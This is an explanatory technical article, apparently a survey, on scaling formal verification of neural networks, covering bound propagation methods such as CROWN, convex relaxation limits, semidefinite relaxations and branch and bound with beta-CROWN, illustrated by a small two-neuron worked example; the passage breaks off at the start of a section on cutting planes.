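# Scaling neural network verification: GPUs, branch and bound, learned splitting rules and the size of frontier models

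## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, or for an input that breaks the property. Ordinary testing checks only a finite number of inputs, while a verifier has to account for every input in the set, and there are usually infinitely many. The strongest verifiers use graphics processors (GPUs) to calculate bounds on the network's output, and they split the problem into cases when those bounds are too loose to prove the property. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems.

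Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine for computing factorials always stops and always returns the right number. Such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the right answer. Nobody has one for recognising a cat in a photograph or translating English into Hindi, which is why people train networks for these tasks. Albarghouthi therefore sets aside full correctness and considers narrower properties that someone can write down, such as that a small change to a photograph does not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network turns an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

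### Neurons, parameters and a small example

A network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed activation function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Training sets their values, and the verifier does not change them.

Much of the verification literature starts from the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation function, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron is on when its input is positive, passing the value through unchanged, and off when its input is negative, outputting zero. Both states are simple, and the difficulty of verification comes from not knowing which one applies.

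A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2
- y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2)

It has six weights (five equal to 1, one equal to −1), and all its constants are zero. Let x1 and x2 each range from −1 to 1. The claim to check is that y ≤ 2.5.

### The query and its possible answers

In general, a verifier receives a network f, a set X of inputs and a property Q of the output, and has to decide whether

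for all x in X, Q(f(x)) holds.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a precondition on the input that must imply a postcondition on the output. In the small example, the precondition is that both inputs lie in [−1, 1], and the postcondition is y ≤ 2.5.

The negation of every such statement is that X contains a counterexample, an input x for which Q(f(x)) fails. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so a verifier can work on either. Most search for a counterexample, and if they prove that none exists, the original property holds. Solvers therefore label a query SAT (satisfiable) when a counterexample exists and UNSAT when none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds. The terms "refuted" for SAT and "proved" for UNSAT are easier to follow.

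It often helps to express the property as a single number. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines a margin h(x) from the network's output, and the property holds if h(x) > 0 for every x in the input set. Verification therefore depends on how small the margin can get. In the example, the margin is 2.5 − y, and the claim holds as long as the margin never drops below zero.

In practice, a query also has a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines a competition problem as a network, a property and a timeout. There are three possible answers. "Proved" means that no input in the set breaks the property. "Refuted" means that the verifier has found an input that does. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a timeout. A correct proof or refutation earns ten points, an unknown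 earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Researchers study local robustness more than any other property. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as δ-locally-robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ. This norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image, no pixel value changes by more than δ. The corresponding margin is the score of the expected class minus the highest score among the other classes.

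This property covers only one input and its neighbourhood, so a proof for one photograph does not apply to another. As Katz and colleagues define it, the property does not require the network to label the original input correctly. They also defined a global version that covers all inputs, which requires encoding two copies of the network side by side. They could prove it only for small networks.

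### Solving the example by cases

Over the whole input square, h1 and h2 each range from −2 to 2. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual classification, in which a ReLU neuron is active if the lower bound on its input is above zero, inactive if the upper bound is zero or less, and unstable otherwise. Both neurons here are unstable, so each can be on or off. That makes four cases, and in each one y is a linear expression.

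| h1 | h2 | Where this happens | Output y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 2, anywhere along the edge x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, so the claim y ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5. The input (1, 0) would be a counterexample to the claim y ≤ 1.5, since h1 and h2 both equal 1 there and y equals 2.

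Four cases are easy to check, but each further unstable neuron can double the count, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of on and off. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that settling the state of one unstable ReLU neuron halves the worst case. With 300 unstable neurons, the worst case is about 2 × 10^90 combinations, too many to list. Katz and colleagues also proved the general problem NP-complete.

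But many of these combinations may not occur for any input in the set, and the number of unstable neurons depends on how large the set is. If the example is restricted to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, both h1 and h2 stay between 0.1 and 1.4. Both neurons are then always on, so y is 2·x1 and there are no separate cases to consider. Real networks behave similarly. At one test point, Katz and colleagues needed 14,560 seconds to prove local robustness for δ = 0.1 and 6 seconds for δ = 0.01.

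### Why testing can refute but not prove

A single counterexample disproves a claim, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. Testing individual inputs can't prove the claim, however many of them pass. Suppose the claim about the example were y ≤ 1.99. It is false, but the inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the edge x1 = 1, covering about 1/400 of the square. There is roughly a 78% chance that 100 random inputs would all miss the strip.

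An adversarial attack is a smarter search that follows the slope of the output towards a violation. On this network it would usually succeed within a few steps. But in a quarter of the square both neurons are off and the output is flat, so an attack that starts there has no slope to follow.

Zhou and colleagues showed that strong attacks can miss counterexamples in networks built to defeat them. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else nearby. They then ran strong attacks, including one with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks had missed. On the two networks where they measured it, the planted inputs lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from the point where the network's answer flips back to the correct one. These networks are artificial, so the result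 does not measure how often ordinary networks contain such inputs, but it does show that a failed attack does not prove that no counterexample exists.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. *FAME* (2026) describes the two terms as "no false positives" and "no false negatives".

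Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Checking every on/off case, as in the table above, is both sound and complete, but it may take impractically long. Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute an upper limit on the output that is always valid but may be too high. If such a method proves only that y ≤ 3 in the example, it has to answer "unknown" to the claim that y ≤ 2.5, even though the claim holds. Complete verifiers also answer "unknown" when they run out of time. An "unknown" means only that the verifier could not settle the claim, which may be true or false.

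Bugs in a verifier's code can also make it unsound, even if its method is sound in theory. When Zhou and colleagues ran well-known verifiers on their rigged networks, three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported some of the false properties as proved. The errors in the first two came from a shared library that always treated two settings of an averaging layer as equal, with no warning when they differed. The library's developers have since fixed it. Marabou's errors may have come from its interaction with an external solver, but nobody has identified the cause.

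Errors like these are hard to catch. An outsider can check a refutation by trying the input that comes with it, but a proof that no such input exists may rest on millions of steps. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that verifiers should output certificates that a much simpler program can check.

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and where even the order of additions can change the result. A proof about the idealised network therefore does not automatically hold for the program that runs. The difference will rarely matter when a property holds by a comfortable margin, but it can matter close to the boundary. Researchers have constructed floating-point counterexamples to properties that a verifier had proved over the real numbers.

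### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues then published Reluplex and tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

The system originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side). Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, for a total of 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters.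 Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network whose inputs vary continuously.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU neuron's output to differ from the value its input implies, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. If it has to repair the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into a case where that neuron is on and a case where it is off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons tightened the limits enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

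They posed ten properties, some for many networks and some for just one. The first is that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than 2^300. On another property, it found an input where the network's output differed from the old lookup table's, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. It reached no verdict on a third property.

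ACAS Xu has remained a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 three verifiers settled all 186 of its queries within 116 seconds each. The largest network they describe has 138 million parameters, while frontier language models have hundreds of billions or more. The scale gap is the ratio between the size of those models and the size of the networks on which verifiers can settle useful properties. It is not yet known whether faster hardware and better ways of splitting can close this gap while the models keep growing.

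## Bounding the output without splitting

A verifier can often prove a property by bound propagation, without going through any on/off cases. It passes guaranteed limits from layer to layer until it reaches the output.

To keep the calculation quick, the verifier replaces the network with a relaxation, a simpler set or function that contains the network's true behaviour. In the small example above, any valid upper limit on y of 2.5 or less proves the claim.

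### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Consider a linear layer z = Wx + b. A positive weight contributes most when its input is at the top of its range, and a negative weight when its input is at the bottom. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The limits for the layer are then

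- lower: l_z = W⁺ l_x + W⁻ u_x + b
- upper: u_z = W⁺ u_x + W⁻ l_x + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, h1 and h2 each range over [−2, 2] and their ReLU outputs over [0, 2], so 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, which does not prove the claim. For y to reach 4, h1 and h2 would both have to equal 2, which requires x1 = 2, outside the input set. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. Albarghouthi gives a simpler case, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 the intervals give [−1, 1].

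### CROWN

CROWN keeps a linear function of the input where IBP keeps a number, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. Linear layers need no relaxation. Neither do stable neurons, since each equals either zero or its own input. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the two enclosing lines as

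λ·h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u/(u − l) · (h − l), with λ anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it takes these steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU neurons.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
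3. Substitute the linear layer that feeds those neurons, which turns the bound into a weighted sum over the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum largest.

The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to run the same procedure for the neurons in earlier layers.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5h + 1. Both neurons have positive weights in y, so

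y ≤ (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The input x2 cancels, which improves the limit from 4 to 3. That is still too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5.

### α-CROWN

Every slope λ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give tighter bounds. CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule. α-CROWN treats the slope of each unstable neuron as a parameter α and adjusts it by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Since every slope in this range gives a valid bound, the verifier can stop after any step and use the best bound so far.

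Tuning α improves the lower limit in the example. With α = 1 for both neurons, y ≥ h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With α = 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. But the upper limit on y stays at 3 for every α, because it uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. Any line that stays above ReLU on [l, u] must be at or above ReLU's values at l and u, so no such line is lower than the one joining those two points.

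Tuning α can affect an upper limit when a neuron has a negative weight. If the output were ReLU(h1) − ReLU(h2), α = 1 would give an upper limit of 3, while any α from 0 to 0.5 would give 2, the true maximum. In deeper networks, tuning also narrows the ranges of later neurons, which lowers their upper lines. Here the ranges of h1 and h2 are already exact, so tuning can't narrow them.

### Zonotopes and star sets

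A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, c₀ + c₁ε₁ + … + c_mε_m, where each symbol varies from −1 to 1. Neurons that depend on the same inputs share symbols, so linear layers remain exact. For an unstable ReLU, a common method scales the expression by u/(u − l) and adds a new symbol to cover the error. In the example, x1 = ε₁ and x2 = ε₂ give y = 1 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ + 0.5ε₄, which lies in [−1, 3]. The lower limit is negative because this method encloses ReLU in a parallelogram, whose lower edge must be parallel to the upper one. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, give the complexity of an operation as at least the number of symbols times the number of dimensions. Their verifier, PyRAT, can merge symbols to save time, at some loss of precision.

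A star set also has a centre and weighted directions, but its weights can be subject to any linear constraints. Requiring each ReLU output to be at least zero and at least its input cuts the parallelogram down to a triangle. The verifiers NNV and nnenum use star sets. PyRAT supports a close relative, the constrained zonotope, which adds those two constraints for each unstable neuron. In the example, these constraints raise the lower limit to 0 and leave the upper limit at 3. Finding a tight limit now requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Lemesle and colleagues avoid an external solver by working on the dual problem, in which any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound and gradient steps improve it.

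### The convex relaxation barrier

All the methods since IBP have given the same upper bound of 3. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explained why in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The tightest convex set around the graph of an unstable ReLU with output z is the triangle given by z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z ≤ u/(u − l) · (h − l). If a verifier uses this triangle for every unstable neuron, bounding the network's output becomes a linear program. They showed that CROWN, zonotopes and several methods based on dual problems all approximate the solution of that program, so none of them can give a tighter bound than its optimum. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

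In the example, the barrier is 3. At the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 both equal 1, so both ReLU outputs are 1. The triangle allows each output to be as high as 1.5, and the linear program allows both to reach 1.5 at once.

To measure the effect on real networks, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs exactly, including those that bound each neuron. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. One network, trained to resist attacks, had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, a fast approximate method failed to certify 71.3% of the test images. The exact linear program reduced this to 61.6%. An exact solver with a one-hour limit showed that the true figure was at most 34.4%, so the relaxation accounted for at least 27 percentage points. The loss was much smaller on a network trained with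 the relaxation in mind, where the linear program left 17.2% uncertified and the true figure was 14.5%.

The barrier applies only when each ReLU is relaxed as a function of its own weighted sum h. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it by relaxing ReLU over the separate inputs that make up h, still one neuron at a time. In the example, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ −1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2. Similarly, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

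### Multi-neuron relaxations

The other way past the barrier is to relax several neurons together. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) describes this as computing the convex hull, the smallest convex set, around the joint inputs and outputs of several neurons in a layer. Separate intervals allow the pair (h1, h2) to be anywhere in a square. In fact the pair always lies in the diamond |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2, whose corners are (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). At all four corners, ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2) equals 0.5(h1 + h2) + 1. The sum of ReLUs is a convex function, so it cannot rise above that linear function anywhere inside the diamond. Therefore

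y ≤ 0.5(h1 + h2) + 1 = x1 + 1 ≤ 2.

CROWN's separate lines had a constant of 2 in place of the 1.

Doing this exactly for a whole layer takes time exponential in the number of neurons, so practical methods work with small groups. Singh and colleagues published an early one, k-ReLU, in 2019. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) reports a comparison in which k-ReLU certified 506 input regions, against 316 for a verifier that relaxed each neuron separately.

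k-ReLU solves each group's hull exactly, which limits how many groups it can handle. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, used an approximate hull algorithm that runs in polynomial time and can process up to 100 times as many groups. PRIMA forms overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. It encloses the possible inputs of each group in a shape with at most 3^k − 1 faces, where k is the group size: 8 for a pair of neurons and 242 for five. (For h1 and h2, this shape is exactly the diamond.) It then cuts the shape where a neuron switches on or off, bounds each piece, and joins the pieces into one convex set. The inequalities from all the groups go into a linear program.

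Depending on the network, Müller and colleagues verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. They also verified a self-driving network with more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduced the computation by relaxing only two or three neurons jointly and the rest singly. They chose the neurons with a score adapted from a splitting rule, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting has poor single-neuron bounds. Their inequalities combine the neurons with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 4 patterns for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four.

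They added the method to the Marabou verifier and applied it once per query, before any splitting. With a limit of nearly four hours per query, the selective method settled 301 of 344 robustness queries on small MNIST networks. Marabou settled 202 with DeepPoly, a single-neuron method closely related to CROWN, and 94 with joint bounds for nearly all the neurons. Average time was 17% lower than with DeepPoly, although the averages cover only the queries that each version settled. On one network with a softmax layer, however, joint bounds for nearly all the neurons settled all 36 queries, while the selective method settled 29. The tests show that choosing neurons carefully helps Marabou, but they did not include PRIMA or any GPU-based verifier, so they do not show whether it beats the strongest tools.

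*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the single-neuron barrier to a "universal convex barrier", which means multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for general ReLU networks. The paper restores completeness by either adding specially designed neurons to the network or dividing the input set into convex pieces.

### Semidefinite relaxations

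A semidefinite relaxation links all the neurons through their products. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced z = ReLU(h) with three equivalent conditions: z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0. Because the last condition involves products, they collected the products of all the inputs and neurons in a matrix. They required only that this matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), as every true matrix of products is. This gives a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

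They illustrated the method with the same two neurons as the example here. On the input square, the relaxation in effect replaces x1 and x2 with vectors of length at most 1, and each input's value is its vector's component along a fixed direction. For given vectors, the largest y it allows is the component of x1 along that direction plus half the sum of the lengths of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. This is largest when x1 has length 1 and points along the fixed direction, and x2 has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, which gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is above the true maximum but low enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

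The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear program's can grow with network size. For one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the linear program's bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

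They also tested a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist attacks. The linear program certified none of the test images, while the semidefinite program left 18% uncertified. An attack succeeded on 9%, so the true error lay between 9% and 18%. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program.

The time needed to solve a full semidefinite relaxation grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. Its method adds one parameter per layer to α-CROWN, whereas a full semidefinite program needs about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons.

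SDP-CROWN applies when the input set is a ball, which limits the Euclidean size of a change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel). Ordinary CROWN encloses the ball in a box to draw its lines, and in n dimensions the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN can keep the slopes of those lines but calculates their constant terms for the ball itself. Chiu and colleagues proved that this tightens the constant by up to a factor of √n for a single ReLU layer with inputs centred on zero.

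Their largest test network had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, and classified small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They measured verified accuracy, the share of 200 images that the network classified correctly and for which the verifier proved the classification robust.

| Method | Verified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 seconds |
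| β-CROWN, which adds splitting | 5% | 289 seconds |
| Product of each layer's maximum stretch | 47.5% | 1.2 seconds in total |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 seconds |
| Ceiling set by attacks | 72.5% | – |

The third row is a simple baseline that multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. It beat α-CROWN easily, which shows how poorly box-based bounds suit this kind of input set. The researchers had also retrained all the networks to keep these factors small, which helps the baseline. On a small MNIST network, SDP-CROWN captured only part of the benefit of a full semidefinite program, reaching 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 53% in about 18 minutes. None of these results apply to the more common robustness queries that limit each pixel separately.

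### How time and memory grow

A network with d layers of h neurons each has about h² weights per layer, so running it on one input takes about d·h² multiplications. IBP needs about twice as many if it tracks the midpoint and half-width of each interval.

CROWN costs far more because it needs limits for the neurons inside the network as well as for the output. To bound one neuron, it works back through the layers before it, on average about d/2 of them, at h² multiplications each. It does this once for the lower limit and once for the upper, which makes about d·h² in total. Bounding one neuron therefore costs about as much as running the network once. If N neurons need limits,

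time ≈ N·d·h².

If every neuron needs bounds, N = d·h and the time is about d²·h³, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by 4 and doubling the width multiplies it by 8. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has 10 million weights, and CROWN needs about 100 billion multiplications, 10,000 times as many as a single run of the network. A verifier can reduce N by first computing interval bounds, which take little compute, and skipping the neurons these already prove stable. α-CROWN repeats the calculation at every gradient step and also has to compute the gradients.

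Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate that memory use peaks at about (d + C)·h² numbers, of which d·h² are the weights. C is the number of coefficient matrices that CROWN holds at once. Each matrix has a row for every neuron being bounded and a column for every neuron in the layer CROWN has reached, so bounding fewer neurons at a time makes the matrices smaller. The estimate leaves out the slopes in α-CROWN, which can take more memory than everything else. If every bounded neuron has its own slopes for the unstable neurons before it, the number of slopes can approach N², which is 100 million in the network with 10 million weights.

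### Why bounds loosen with depth

Interval errors compound even without ReLUs. Suppose a network applies the example's weights repeatedly, replacing (x1, x2) with (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) at each layer. Two layers give (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range doubles every two layers, while the interval doubles at every layer. After ten layers the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval is [−1024, 1024]. This compounding of error is called the wrapping effect.

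CROWN would be exact on that network, since its errors come only from unstable ReLUs. At h = 0, the upper line is −l·u/(u − l) above the true value. This gap is r/2 for a neuron whose range is [−r, r], so a wider range means a larger error. The error then widens the ranges in the next layer, which increases the gaps there and can make more neurons unstable. Müller and colleagues note that the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

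Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's inner limits with intervals to save memory, and their results show how much those limits matter. In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the output bounds matched ordinary CROWN's almost exactly with two layers, but shifted by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. All the bounds remained valid, but a shift as large as 792 makes them useless for most proofs.

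The small example shows how one loose bound affects later layers. Suppose the next layer contains the neuron ReLU(y − 2.5). Since y never exceeds 2, this neuron is always off. But α-CROWN's bound of y ≤ 3 puts the neuron's input between −2.5 and 0.5, so the verifier must treat it as unstable and allow an output of up to 0.5. If the following layer multiplies that output by 10, the error becomes 5. With the joint bound y ≤ 2, the verifier can prove that the neuron is off, so the neuron adds no error.

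## Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose to prove a property, as y ≤ 3 was for the claim y ≤ 2.5, the verifier can divide the query into smaller subproblems, which usually have tighter bounds. Branch and bound does this systematically. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the query itself, and repeats four steps:

1. Bound the output over each open subproblem.
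2. Discard every subproblem whose bound proves the property.
3. For each subproblem that remains, choose a neuron or an input dimension to split.
4. Replace the subproblem with its two halves and return to step 1.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the property is false, and if time runs out first, the answer is "unknown". The subproblems form a tree with the original query at the root and the discarded subproblems as leaves.

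In the small example, the verifier first splits on h1 and then on h2:

| Subproblem | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole input square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split h1 |
| h1 off | 0.5·h2 + 1 ≤ 2 | discard |
| h1 on | h1 + 0.5·h2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split h2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | discard |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | discard |

With h1 off, only h2 contributes to y, and its upper line never rises above 2. With h1 on, the bound stays at 3. At the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, but the relaxation still allows h2 to be 1. Splitting h2 removes that error, and three leaves prove the claim.

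Listing every combination took four cases. The leaf with h1 off covers two of them, because its bound holds whether h2 is on or off. In a larger network with 300 unstable neurons, a leaf that the verifier discards after ten splits covers up to 2^290 combinations.

### Splitting neurons or inputs

The verifier can also split the input set. Splitting the example at x1 = 0 gives CROWN bounds of about 1.33 on the left half, which proves the claim there, and 2.67 on the right. Splitting the right half again at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three leaves are enough here too. If the verifier splits x2 at its midpoints instead, it needs four leaves.

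A neuron split completely removes the relaxation error of one ReLU, while an input split narrows the ranges of many neurons at once but often only shrinks their errors. The difference matters when a property holds with zero margin. For example, the three neuron-split leaves above also prove the claim y ≤ 2. Input splits with CROWN bounds never prove it, because h2 changes sign at the corner (1, 1), and the upper bound on y stays slightly above 2 for any box around that corner, however small.

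Input splitting works best when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range would give 2^3072 boxes, and cutting the range of a single pixel value barely changes the bound. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs for controllers and other networks with few inputs, and split neurons for image classifiers.

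### β-CROWN

Splitting a neuron adds the constraint h ≥ 0 if the neuron is on, or h ≤ 0 if it is off. CROWN can replace the split ReLU with a straight line, but it cannot use the constraint itself. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that does use it.

In the leaf where both neurons are on, y = 2·x1. Both neurons are on only where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0, and adding these constraints gives x1 ≥ 0, so the true lower bound on y is 0. If the verifier ignores the constraints, it minimizes 2·x1 over the whole input square and gets a lower bound of −2, which is worse than the bound of 0 that α-CROWN had proved before any split.

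β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier β that is zero or more. Since h1 and h2 are both non-negative on this leaf, subtracting multiples of them can only lower the value:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

The minimum of the right-hand side over the square is −|2 − β1 − β2| − |β1 − β2|. With both multipliers at zero, this is −2, the same as CROWN's bound. With both at 0.5 it is −1, and with both at 1 all the terms cancel, which gives y ≥ 0. For a neuron that is off, the method adds β·h instead of subtracting it.

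In a deeper network, the verifier adds these terms as the backward pass reaches each layer with split neurons, then continues as in CROWN. It tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

Earlier verifiers handled split constraints by solving a linear program for every subproblem. Linear programming solvers are slow on large networks and hard to run in parallel on a GPU. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program when α and β are optimal and the limits on inner neurons are held fixed. As with the slopes α, every allowed value of β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few gradient steps.

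Linear programs also detected combinations of splits that no input can satisfy. Suppose x1 in the example is restricted to between 0.5 and 1. Each neuron can still be off for some inputs, but both can't be off at once, since that would require x1 ≤ 0. CROWN alone can't detect this. In β-CROWN, the lower limit on y for the leaf where both are off is 0 + β1·h1 + β2·h2, which equals 2β·x1 when both multipliers equal β. Since x1 is at least 0.5, the limit is at least β and rises without end as β grows. No real output could satisfy this, so the leaf must be empty and the verifier can discard it. With this check, branch and bound using β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks.

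Wang and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The results for the network called Base were:

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for each subproblem | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| GPU bounds without split constraints | 695 seconds | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, same splitting rule as the first row | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |

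β-CROWN explored about 500 times as many branches as the linear programming method in a tenth of the time. Dividing average time by average branches gives 2.3 seconds per branch for the linear programs and less than half a millisecond for β-CROWN. The figures for the older methods come from their own developers, so some of the difference may be due to hardware. On the network called Deep the gap was wider, at 2,751 seconds against 6.

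Splitting also gets past the convex relaxation barrier. The barrier still limits the bound on each subproblem, but the relaxations tighten as the subproblems shrink. If the verifier stops early, the loosest bound among the current subproblems and leaves holds for the whole query. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the multi-neuron method PRIMA verified 59.8% of images in an average of 42 seconds. β-CROWN with splitting verified 72.7% in 7 seconds, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 73.2%.

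### Functions other than ReLU

ReLU is unusually easy to split because it bends only at zero and is straight on either side, whereas a curved function is still curved after a split. For example, the closest parallel lines above and below h² on [−2, 2] are 4 apart. Splitting at 0 reduces the gap to 1 on each half, and every further halving divides it by four, but it never reaches zero. Wang and colleagues note that this makes completeness hard to guarantee for such functions.

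The best place to split is also less obvious. The midpoint is a natural choice for h², but a sigmoid is almost flat over most of the range from −1 to 10, so splitting at the midpoint, 4.5, would leave most of the curve in one half. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, calculate good split points in advance and store them in a lookup table, so the verifier doesn't have to optimise them during the search. Their framework, GenBaB, handles networks with general nonlinear functions, as well as computations that are not purely neural networks, such as the alternating-current power flow equations used to plan the operation of electricity grids. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024.

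### Cutting planes

A tighter relaxation lets the verifier discard subproblems earlier. Cutting planes are extra linear inequalities that tighten it. They come from mixed-integer programming (MIP), which gives each unstable neuron a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If r is the neuron's output and its input h lies in [l, u], then

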